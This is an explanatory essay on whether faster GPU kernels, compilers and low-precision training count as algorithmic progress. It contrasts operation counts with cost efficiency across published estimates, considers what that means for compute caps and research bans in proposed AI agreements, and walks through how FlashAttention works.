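# Whether GPU kernels, compilers and low-precision training count as algorithmic progress

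## What a training run costs, and where kernels, compilers and number formats enter

During training, specialised chips carry out an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and the AI model gets better at predicting its data. Large runs are expensive, and companies save money on them in two ways. They use better learning methods and data, so that a model reaches a given ability with fewer operations. They also make the chips carry out the same operations faster by rewriting low-level code, storing numbers in fewer bits, or dividing the work more efficiently among thousands of chips. We can call this work on speed systems engineering.

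A company paying for a training run has little reason to distinguish between using fewer operations and paying less for each one. The difference starts to matter in proposals to halt or slow frontier AI, some of which would cap the size of training runs and also ban research that makes AI more capable. Suppose that under such an agreement, an engineer rewrites the code for a permitted run so that it finishes in half the time on the same chips and produces the same model, apart from rounding. Whether she has done banned research may depend on what "algorithmic progress" means. She has made a good deal of it if the term means reaching an ability for less money, but none if it means reaching that ability with fewer operations.

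### Operations and loss

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Developers also track the loss on held-out text, which isn't used for training. After each batch of text, the software works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it.

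Almost all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A single multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. Developers can estimate the total number of operations before a run begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains the usual rule. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. The whole run therefore needs roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

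The open language model Apertus is a good check on the rule. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The developers' report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates 6.74 × 10²⁴. The rule gives a slightly lower figure because it leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another.

### Chips, kernels, compilers and number formats

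The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many thousands of these operations at once. Chip capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100. A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. Two kernels for the same operation can differ widely in speed, largely because fetching numbers from the chip's main memory is slow compared with multiplying them. A good kernel fetches each number as few times as possible and does as much as it can with it before writing a result back.

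Most researchers never write a kernel. They describe a model in a general programming language, and a compiler turns the description into instructions for the chip. The compiler can also reorder operations or merge neighbouring ones. For example, it can merge a multiplication with the addition that follows, so that the chip doesn't write the product to memory and read it back before adding.

A number format, or precision, sets how many bits represent each number and how those bits are divided between range and fine detail. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range. FP8 uses eight bits and FP4 uses four. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory, and recent chips process them faster, but they are rounded more coarsely. Erben and colleagues put the H100's peak at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and note that 8-bit formats typically double the rate.

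Parallelism divides one training run among many chips, and large runs are impossible without it. The main Apertus run used about 6 million GPU-hours, which would have taken a single chip almost 700 years. The Apertus developers estimate that 4,096 chips could do the job in about 90 days with a working set-up. The chips must exchange results continually, and they do no useful arithmetic while they wait for one another.

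Utilization, often called model FLOP utilization or MFU, is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful model computation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports that its H100s averaged 558 trillion operations per second, or 56% of the advertised peak of 989 trillion. It also reports that this was 70% of 794.5 trillion, an outside estimate of the fastest rate an H100 can sustain in matrix multiplication. If that estimate is right, even flawless software could reach only about 80% of the advertised peak.

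Few runs do so well. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range for language models, and attribute the losses to limits on how fast a chip can move data through its memory and to calculations that must wait for others to finish. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds network latency and software overhead to the list, and cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. At the low end, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 21% in steady pretraining on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow minutes after each restart. A B300 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, so 21% is about 470 trillion, less than the *Deep Ignorance* team got from a chip with under half the peak. The models and clusters were different, so the comparison doesn't rank the engineers, but it does suggest that the peak rate alone is a poor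 guide to cost.

The Beam figure also depends on whether recomputation is counted. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later. The Beam team leaves this recomputation out, as is usual for MFU, so a chip can be doing more computation than its utilization suggests.

### The cost identity

These quantities fit together in one line. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, estimates the operations in a run as the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times their peak rate, times utilization. Turning the formula round gives the chip-seconds that a known number of operations will take, and multiplying by a price gives the bill:

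Cost = F / (P × U) × price per chip-second

F is the number of operations needed to reach a given loss, P is the chip's peak rate in the chosen number format, and U is utilization. If F = 10²⁴, P = 10¹⁵ per second and U = 0.4, each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and the run takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds. That is about 694,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A thousand chips would finish in 29 days.

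| Change to the run | F | P | U | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 0.4 | 694,000 | $1.39 million |
| Better kernels, compiler or parallelism | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 0.6 | 463,000 | $0.93 million |
| Smaller number format | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.4 | 347,000 | $0.69 million |
| Better learning method | 5 × 10²³ | 10¹⁵ | 0.4 | 347,000 | $0.69 million |
| All three together | 5 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.6 | 116,000 | $0.23 million |

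The run costs the same with the smaller format as with the better learning method, but of the two, only the learning method reduces the number of operations. With the smaller format, the run still performs 10²⁴ operations, and under the European Commission's rules an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Together, all three changes cut the cost sixfold but only halve the operation count.

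New model designs, better training procedures and better data lower F. A 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress this way, as a fall in the training computation needed for the same capability. Its author's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Smaller number formats raise P on a chip the developer already has. Buying a faster chip also raises P, but that is hardware progress. Kernels, compilers and parallelism raise U.

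F can be measured on its own. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do machine-learning research, includes a task in which entrants cut the training operations per token while keeping the loss under a fixed threshold. The organisers count operations on the uncompiled model, so a better compiler does not lower the count.

Real changes are less tidy than those in the table. A smaller format doubles P on paper, but the network between the chips and any steps left in 16 bits may not speed up to match, in which case U falls and the saving is less than half. Coarser rounding may also make the model learn less from each token, which raises F. Utilization cannot exceed 1, so from a starting point of 0.4 no kernel or compiler can make the run more than two and a half times cheaper, and the practical limit on an H100 is a gain of about two times. Nobody knows of a comparable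 lower limit on F.

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training its language model took about 250,000 GPU-hours, priced at €2 each, or €500,000 in all. Average utilization, U, was around 21%, with stretches at 31%. If the whole run had stayed at 31%, the identity implies that the same operations would have produced the same model in about 170,000 GPU-hours, saving about €160,000.

Outsiders' guesses at U can be far off. *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting existing language models to a different way of generating text, assumed a utilization of 40% and estimated that an earlier model, LLaDA, took about 77,500 GPU-hours to train. LLaDA's developers had reported 130,000, which implies a utilization of 23.9%.

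The price term changes for reasons unrelated to engineering. Two dollars an hour is a round number. One index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The unmodified run in the table costs $1.9 million at the first price and $2.5 million at the second. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the price of the same chip falling by more than half, from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Companies that own their chips pay no rent, so *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) adds up their hardware depreciation over the hours used, an allowance for networking, and energy. It describes rental prices as simpler to work with but less representative of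 what developers spend. Chip-hours avoid most of these problems and are the better measure of what an engineer has saved.

### Why proposals pair caps with research restrictions

A training cap is a legal limit on the size of a training run, measured in operations, chip capacity, money or some other unit. Restricted research is research that an agreement or law would ban or place under monitoring because it advances AI capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

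The case for having both a cap on operations and a ban on research follows from F. A cap holds down capability only as long as a given capability keeps needing the same number of operations, and researchers keep bringing that number down. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls threefold each year. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations on the day the agreement begins would take less than 10²² a little over four years later, and anyone could then train for it without asking permission. At Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year, this would take two years. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but Scher and colleagues expect that it would eventually have to cover consumer computers, which they doubt anyone could monitor and do not think anyone should. They also worry about sudden jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models,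 alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A ban on research without a cap would also fail, since developers could keep gaining capability with larger runs of known methods.

This argument concerns F, which the engineer doesn't change by halving the running time. Her work still matters for the draft's limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, partly because that many chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The two-year estimate assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, the same chips would need almost five years.

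## Two meanings of algorithmic progress

An engineer who halves a training run's time on the same chips doubles the utilization, U, but does not change F, the number of operations needed to reach a given loss. Writers disagree about whether this counts as algorithmic progress. The disagreement is easy to miss because they use the term for two different ratios.

To define the two, fix a loss and compare an old way of training with a new way that reaches the same loss:

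Operation-efficiency gain = F_old / F_new

Cost-efficiency gain = (F_old / F_new) × (P_new / P_old) × (U_new / U_old)

The second formula assumes that a chip-second costs the same before and after. If the new run uses a faster chip, the gain includes hardware progress, so it matters whether an estimate corrects for that.

These formulas give the engineer a score of 1 for operation efficiency and 2 for cost efficiency. A learning method that halves F scores 2 on both if it runs as well as the old one.

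### Counting operations

Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the narrow meaning in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked how many operations it takes to train an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off modern interest in neural networks. For each later network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images it had to process before it matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and each pass took half as many operations.

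Hernandez and Brown also looked at the cost of training in dollars. The number of operations needed to reach a harder accuracy target had fallen tenfold over four years. Entrants in DAWNBench, a public contest for cheap and fast training, had cut the cost of reaching the same target from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. Dividing one improvement by the other would be meaningless because they have different starting points and cover different periods. Hernandez and Brown wanted to isolate the effect of better learning methods, and they point out that a dollar figure also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilization. OpenAI, where both worked, makes the same point in its summary of the paper.

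Hernandez and Brown also had a practical reason to count operations. In their experience, arithmetic was usually the bottleneck in research, more than memory or communication. Where that is true, operations are a fair proxy for cost, but it often isn't true of today's language-model runs, which have low utilization. Hernandez and Brown also list lower precision, higher GPU utilization and better kernels among the reasons 44 could be an underestimate. They left this engineering out of their count, but they don't seem to have thought it irrelevant to progress.

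For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, put the narrow meaning into a formula. They start from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants.

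With better methods, a new model can do as well as an older one that had more parameters and more data. Ho and colleagues therefore replace N and D with "effective" values that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))  and  D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are yearly rates of progress. Since training takes about 6ND operations, effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff. It grows at the rate g + h even if the number of training operations stays the same. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months, and F for a fixed loss halves every 8 months.

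Ho and colleagues also found a halving time of about eight months when they fitted the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The published version of their paper, with some revised figures, gives a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold fall each year, which matches the rate Scher and colleagues use in their draft agreement.

This calculation uses only four facts about each model: its size, the amount of training data, its publication date and how well it predicts a standard test text. If a faster kernel lets a developer train a larger model on the same budget, the calculation counts the increase in size as growth in computation, not as better methods. The paper's introduction names FlashAttention, a faster kernel for the attention step, among the innovations behind algorithmic progress, but the paper's estimation method cannot capture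 its effect.

Better data, by contrast, does count as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues cannot separate better data from better use of data, since both let a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens. Partly for this reason, the Epoch AI essay on the subject uses the term "software progress" rather than "algorithmic progress".

The essay presents the idea as a graph of capability against training operations. A better method shifts the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the "compute efficiency gain". With a gain of 2, a developer can reach the old capability with half the operations, or use as many as before and reach a capability that would once have taken twice as many. Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the number of operations used.

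If the new curve runs parallel to the old one, a single number describes the gain at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It uses the more common name, compute-equivalent gain, and defines it as a function f(C), where training with the new method on C / f(C) operations gives the same performance as training with the old method on C. In its experiments with models of under 30 million parameters, the transformer needed 7.9 times fewer operations than the LSTM, an earlier design for language models, to reach an easy loss target and 29 times fewer to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2023, the paper estimates a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers.

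When a gain depends on scale, the yearly rate of improvement depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but by zero when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the gain over that baseline stays at a factor of 2.

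Gundlach and colleagues count only operations, and they conclude that this captures algorithmic progress only in part. They note that the count leaves out the time and energy FlashAttention saves, as well as the way parallelism makes large runs more feasible.

### Counting money

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar graph, but with dollars on the horizontal axis. He writes that researchers constantly find ideas that "shift the curve". A "compute multiplier" of 2 lets a company score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He says these ideas can be changes to a model's architecture or ways of "running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware". The engineer's faster code would therefore count as a compute multiplier of 2.

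Amodei adds that new generations of chips also shift the curve. This makes his yearly rate hard to interpret. He cites a 2020 paper by his team that put the shift from algorithmic progress at 1.68 times a year, says that this figure leaves out efficiency and hardware, and guesses that the number is now about 4. He later treats the 4 as the factor by which the cost of training a model of a given quality falls each year. That suggests that it includes gains from better chips, though he doesn't say how much they contribute. His 4 and the rate of nearly 3 from Ho and colleagues measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean that the two estimates agree.

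Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, keep the hardware separate. They treat the path from money to performance as two conversions:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The inner function, f_h, is hardware price performance, which determines how many operations a dollar buys. The outer function, f_a, is algorithmic efficiency, which determines how well a model trained with those operations performs. Pilz and colleagues call the combination of the two "compute efficiency". It is measured in dollars, while Epoch AI's similarly named "compute efficiency gain" is measured in operations.

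The division works well for a new chip or a new learning method, but systems engineering is harder to place. Pilz and colleagues put low-precision number formats under hardware, since chips have to support them. Their equations contain no separate term for utilization. If f_h counts the operations that chips actually perform, a better kernel raises the number performed per dollar and so counts as an improvement in hardware price performance, even though it is software.

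Another approach is to infer progress from the price of reaching a given level of performance. Pilz and colleagues cite the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They also cite the company Mosaic, which said it could match the language model GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the original price. Such comparisons don't require knowing F, P or U, but on their own they don't show which of the three changed.

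Some researchers try to remove hardware's contribution afterwards. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes an estimate of about 3× per year from another paper by Gundlach and co-authors. They looked only at open models, to control for competition, and divided the fall in prices by the fall in hardware prices. The result would still include improvements in kernels and utilization. The estimate also concerns the price of running a finished model, which can fall for reasons that have little to do with training. Byrnes thinks most of the fall comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

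Byrnes also tries to break down one fall in training cost by cause. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 8 from better data and 2.5 from systems engineering.

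On those guesses, operation efficiency rose 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold per year. Cost efficiency rose 100-fold excluding hardware gains (about 1.9-fold per year) and 600-fold including them (about 2.5-fold per year). Byrnes says he isn't an expert and offers the breakdown only as a sanity check, so the individual factors deserve little trust. Still, all three rates describe the same history, and someone could quote any of them as the pace of progress.

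### One kernel, two scores

Byrnes responds to the problem of definition by sorting progress into five categories instead of looking for a single number. The categories are improvements to the learning algorithm, techniques that make long inputs practical, "optimizations", better data, and changes such as training on human feedback that he doesn't think can be expressed as efficiency. Optimizations include parallelism, number formats and kernels such as FlashAttention. He says they wouldn't show up in a count of operations but matter just as much for cost. He treats them separately partly because he thinks there is a limit to how much they can improve, and partly because they are easy to count twice.

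In his example of double counting, a company trains at 60% utilization. It buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilization to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back up to 60%. This makes training 1.5 times as efficient as it was at the low point, but utilization is no higher than it was originally.

Suppose the company expanded from 1,000 chips to 2,000, and its engineers kept utilization at 60% when it would otherwise have fallen to 40%. Its useful computation doubled. An analyst who credits the chips with a factor of 2 and the engineers with a factor of 1.5 will wrongly report a threefold increase. If the engineers are credited with 1.5, the chips account for only 1.33, because 2,000 chips at 40% do the work of 1,333 at 60%.

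Number formats raise the same problem. A company might buy chips that support a coarser format, and its staff might then work out how to train with it without losing much quality. If costs fall by a factor of 1.3, the staff may count the gain as algorithmic progress, while an outsider may attribute it to the chip's higher peak rate and count it as hardware progress. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's rate includes a lot of double counting of both kinds, though he says he is still confused about what Amodei meant.

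The same kernel can receive two scores in one paper. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models could keep improving if developers had no access to more computing power. They rate well-known innovations by compute-equivalent gain, which is the number of operations a baseline model needs divided by the number an equally good but more efficient model needs. They estimate operations by multiplying active parameters by training steps. FlashAttention changes neither, so they give it a gain of 1 under the strict definition. They also report a speed-up of 2 to 4 times, which they call a significant saving of computation in practice.

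They also tested FlashAttention on two small language models. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, making training about 1.5 times as fast, but the efficiency gain measured in operations was exactly 1, meaning no improvement. With the smaller model, training time fell from 106 minutes to 83, and the gain in operations was 1.063. FlashAttention isn't meant to change what the model computes, so the extra 6% is probably ordinary variation between training runs.

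Sanderson and colleagues don't always apply the strict definition. Their lower estimate for sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the others, is 4.8, which combines a saving in parameters with a saving in time per step. Their upper estimate for mixture-of-experts models, 11, is based on GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on better chips. This comparison includes whatever DeepSeek gained from kernels, parallelism and number formats, and they list mixed-precision training among DeepSeek's algorithmic advances. If they had also scored FlashAttention by time, it would have received 2 to 4.

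| Source | Unit | Kernels and utilization | Number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Operations | Left out, so the result may be too low | Left out, so the result may be too low |
| Ho and colleagues | Operations, from N and D | FlashAttention named as an innovation but not measured | Not measured |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Operations | Named as progress that the count leaves out | Not measured |
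| Sanderson and colleagues | Operations, sometimes time or GPU-hours | FlashAttention scores 1, with its speed-up alongside | Part of the GPU-hour comparison |
| Pilz and colleagues | Dollars, in two steps | No separate term | Hardware |
| Amodei | Dollars | Included | Not named separately |
| Byrnes | Five categories | Optimizations | Optimizations, or hardware if they depend on a new chip |

### What each meaning is good for

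The main argument for counting operations is that it isolates learning. The count depends on a model's design and the amount of data it trains on, so it doesn't change with the chips or kernels used. Outsiders can also often calculate it, as Ho and colleagues did for 231 models, largely from published papers. Outside estimates of utilization can be badly wrong, as one was for LLaDA.

The operation count is stable across chips, but it can still vary widely between studies. For the transformer alone, Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7 times, with an interval from 3 to 46. Hernandez and Brown find 61 times on a translation task, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352 times. These estimates are all in operations, but they differ because their baselines, tasks and scales differ. A regulator who wanted to say how much one innovation was worth would have to fix all three.

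The count can also leave out operations that somebody performed. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model distilled from the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much computation to train. The apparent gain of more than 30-fold excludes the computation used to train BERT, which DistilBERT's developers needed first.

Cost efficiency is the better guide to what a developer can afford, and so to how many groups could train a dangerous model next year. Amodei argues that companies spend their savings on smarter models because more capable systems are so valuable. If so, a kernel that halves the cost of training leads to a better model rather than a smaller bill. According to Pilz and colleagues, cheaper training lets more people afford a given level of performance, and lets those who could already afford it reach higher performance. Both effects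 occur whether the saving came from F or from U.

The drawback is that cost depends on rental prices and hardware. Counting chip-hours removes the effect of rental prices, but the same code can still take more chip-hours on one chip than on another. FlashAttention, for example, exploits the gap between how fast a GPU calculates and how fast it moves data. It would presumably save less time on a chip with a smaller gap, even though the algorithm is the same.

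The two meanings come apart most sharply for a method that halves the operations but runs at half the utilization. Suppose a researcher invents a training method of this kind, and a second engineer later writes a kernel that brings utilization back to its old level. With a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the runs compare as follows:

| Run | F | U | Chip-hours | Operation-efficiency gain | Cost-efficiency gain |
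|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10²⁴ | 0.4 | 694,000 | 1 | 1 |
| New method, first version | 5 × 10²³ | 0.2 | 694,000 | 2 | 1 |
| New method, better kernel | 5 × 10²³ | 0.4 | 347,000 | 2 | 2 |

The researcher made all the progress if we count operations, and the engineer made all of it if we count cost. Both conclusions seem unfair, because a company that adopted the researcher's first version would save no money, but without the researcher's method the kernel would have had nothing to speed up. The two measures show the same amount of progress only for the finished product.

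Which contribution matters more depends on what is scarce. Suppose a law caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations, and a developer has plenty of chips. Even the slow first version is valuable to her. If the gain holds at that size, she can use all 10²⁴ operations to reach a loss that the old method would need 2 × 10²⁴ to reach. The run takes 1.39 million chip-hours and saves her no money, but it gets her a result that the cap would otherwise rule out. A developer with a fixed number of chips and a fixed deadline gains nothing from the first version and has to wait for the kernel.

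A research ban that used the narrow meaning would stop the researcher but not the engineer. If the slow method were already public when the ban began, the engineer could legally halve its cost.

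## Kernels and compilers that compute the same function faster

Engineers often make a run cheaper without changing F by cutting the time that chips spend waiting for data. The NVIDIA A100, the predecessor of the H100, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the A100's main memory delivers only 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second. Even at the higher figure, the chip has to perform about 156 operations for each byte it fetches, or 312 for each 16-bit number, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

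Multiplying two large matrices meets this requirement because it uses each number many times. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, multiplication performs about 341 operations per byte moved. Adding the same matrices performs only one operation per six bytes moved (two numbers in and one out), so the chip spends nearly all of its time waiting for data. Dao and colleagues call matrix multiplication compute-bound and addition memory-bound.

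Each of the A100's 108 processors also has 192 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory. Together, these memories deliver about 19 trillion bytes per second, roughly ten times as much as main memory.

### FlashAttention step by step

In attention, the model computes three short lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens and gets a score for each. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

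weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_N))

The output for the token is the average of the values, using these weights.

An input of N tokens produces an N × N matrix of scores. In GPT-2, N is 1,024 and each query has 64 numbers, so the score matrix is 16 times the size of the matrix of queries. An ordinary implementation writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to apply the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values. The chip therefore moves an N × N matrix four times and does little arithmetic each time.

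FlashAttention computes attention in one kernel and never writes the matrix of attention scores to main memory. It loads a tile of keys and values into on-chip memory, scores the keys against a tile of queries, adds the tile's contribution to the output, and discards the scores.

The softmax makes this difficult because its denominator depends on every score in the row, but the kernel has only one tile at a time. Software also normally subtracts the row's largest score from every score before exponentiating, because e^89 is already too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The largest score may be in a tile that the kernel hasn't loaded yet.

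The kernel gets round this with a running softmax, a technique older than FlashAttention. For each row it keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ), and the weighted total of the values so far (o). When it loads a tile with scores s_j and values v_j, it updates all three:

m_new = max(m, largest s_j)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m_new)

o_new = e^(m − m_new) × o + Σ e^(s_j − m_new) × v_j

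After the last tile, it divides o by ℓ, as in *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023). The original kernel divided at every step.

Suppose a row has four scores, 1, 3, 2 and 5, the matching values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each tile holds two of them. (Real values are lists of numbers, but each entry works the same way.)

| Step | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process tile 1 (scores 1 and 3) | 3 | 1.1353 | 21.3534 |
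| Find a larger score in tile 2 and multiply by e^(3 − 5) | 5 | 0.1537 | 2.8899 |
| Add tile 2 (scores 2 and 5) | 5 | 1.2034 | 44.3835 |

The output is 44.3835 / 1.2034 = 36.88, which is also what the ordinary softmax gives with all four scores at once.

Training also has a backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters. This pass uses the attention weights again, so an ordinary implementation keeps them in main memory. FlashAttention stores only the output and the running statistics for each row, and recomputes the scores from the queries and keys. The recomputation adds one matrix multiplication to the six that attention otherwise requires across both passes.

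So the kernel performs more operations in less time. On one A100, with the attention layer of a medium-sized GPT-2, Dao and colleagues measured:

| | Ordinary attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

At the A100's memory speed, just moving the 40.3 gigabytes that standard attention reads and writes takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, about half its running time or more. FlashAttention performs 13% more operations but runs 5.7 times as fast.

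Dao and colleagues also prove that no exact attention method can have asymptotically less memory traffic than FlashAttention for every size of on-chip memory. A computer scientist would call FlashAttention a better algorithm, but it improves on earlier methods by moving fewer bytes rather than performing fewer operations.

The speed-up over a whole training run is smaller, because attention is only part of the work, and its size depends on the baseline. GPT-2 small took 9.5 days to train with the Hugging Face code that many researchers used, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's better-tuned Megatron-LM, and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. FlashAttention was therefore 3.5 times as fast as the Hugging Face code and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM. On BERT-large, with inputs of only 512 tokens, FlashAttention cut a record-setting run from 20.0 minutes to 17.4.

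### Later versions and newer chips

The original FlashAttention kernel still left most of the A100's arithmetic capacity unused. Dao points out that the chip performs ordinary arithmetic at only 19.5 trillion operations per second, a sixteenth of its rate for matrix multiplication. FlashAttention-2 removes some of these slower operations, partly by leaving the division until the end, and spreads the work more evenly over the chip's processors. Models like GPT-3 trained with it reached up to 72% utilization, well above the typical range for large runs.

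However, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak on the H100. The newer chip can move data and multiply matrices at the same time, which the kernel didn't exploit. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) redesigned the kernel to do so. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) then did the same for the B200, an NVIDIA Blackwell chip.

| Version | Chip | Reported speed-up | Share of the chip's peak |
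|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 2–4× over ordinary attention | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | About 2× over the original | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 1.5–2× over FlashAttention-2 | Up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | Up to 1.3× over NVIDIA's own library | Up to 71% |

Multiplying the speed-ups together would be a mistake, since each version has a different baseline and the chips differ. Much of the work on versions 3 and 4 went into regaining the utilization that engineers had already reached on an older chip. The lead over NVIDIA's library was also temporary. NVIDIA adopted many of the techniques, and Zadouri and colleagues report that the library's newer versions perform about as well as FlashAttention-4.

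The B200 needed a new attention kernel because it multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100, but each of its processors still computes only 16 exponentials per clock cycle, compared with 8,192 matrix operations. For a typical tile, the softmax exponentials and the matrix multiplications now take 2,048 cycles each. FlashAttention-4 overlaps the two and computes some of the exponentials on other arithmetic units.

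The kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) is faster still, by an average of 7.3% across 24 test cases on the B200. In causal attention, where each token attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models, the forward pass was 1.5% slower but the backward pass was 8% faster. In a profile of the non-causal forward pass, the matrix units were active in about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the remaining idle time would speed up that kernel by only about 3.7%.

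NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, Rubin, again improves some capabilities more than others. According to vLLM (2026), a project that builds software for running language models, Rubin performs five times as many 4-bit operations per second as the earlier GB200, but has only about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and computes exponentials two to four times as fast. Kernels written for Blackwell work on Rubin, but engineers are already writing new ones tuned for it.

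### What compilers can do on their own

FlashAttention is a handwritten example of operator fusion, which merges several steps into one kernel. Compilers do this automatically in simpler cases. Suppose a model multiplies 100 million 16-bit numbers by a constant, adds another constant, and replaces any negative results with zero. If each step runs as a separate kernel, each kernel reads 200 megabytes and writes 200 megabytes. Moving all 1.2 gigabytes takes about 0.6 milliseconds at 2 trillion bytes per second. A compiler can merge the steps into one kernel that reads each number once and writes only the final result, which does the same arithmetic in about 0.2 milliseconds.

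In training, the saving is often smaller because the backward pass needs some of the intermediate results, so the kernel has to write those to memory anyway. A compiler that only merged neighbouring steps wouldn't have produced FlashAttention, because the softmax needs the whole row of scores before any of its weights are final. Somebody had to realize that the kernel could start early and rescale its partial results later.

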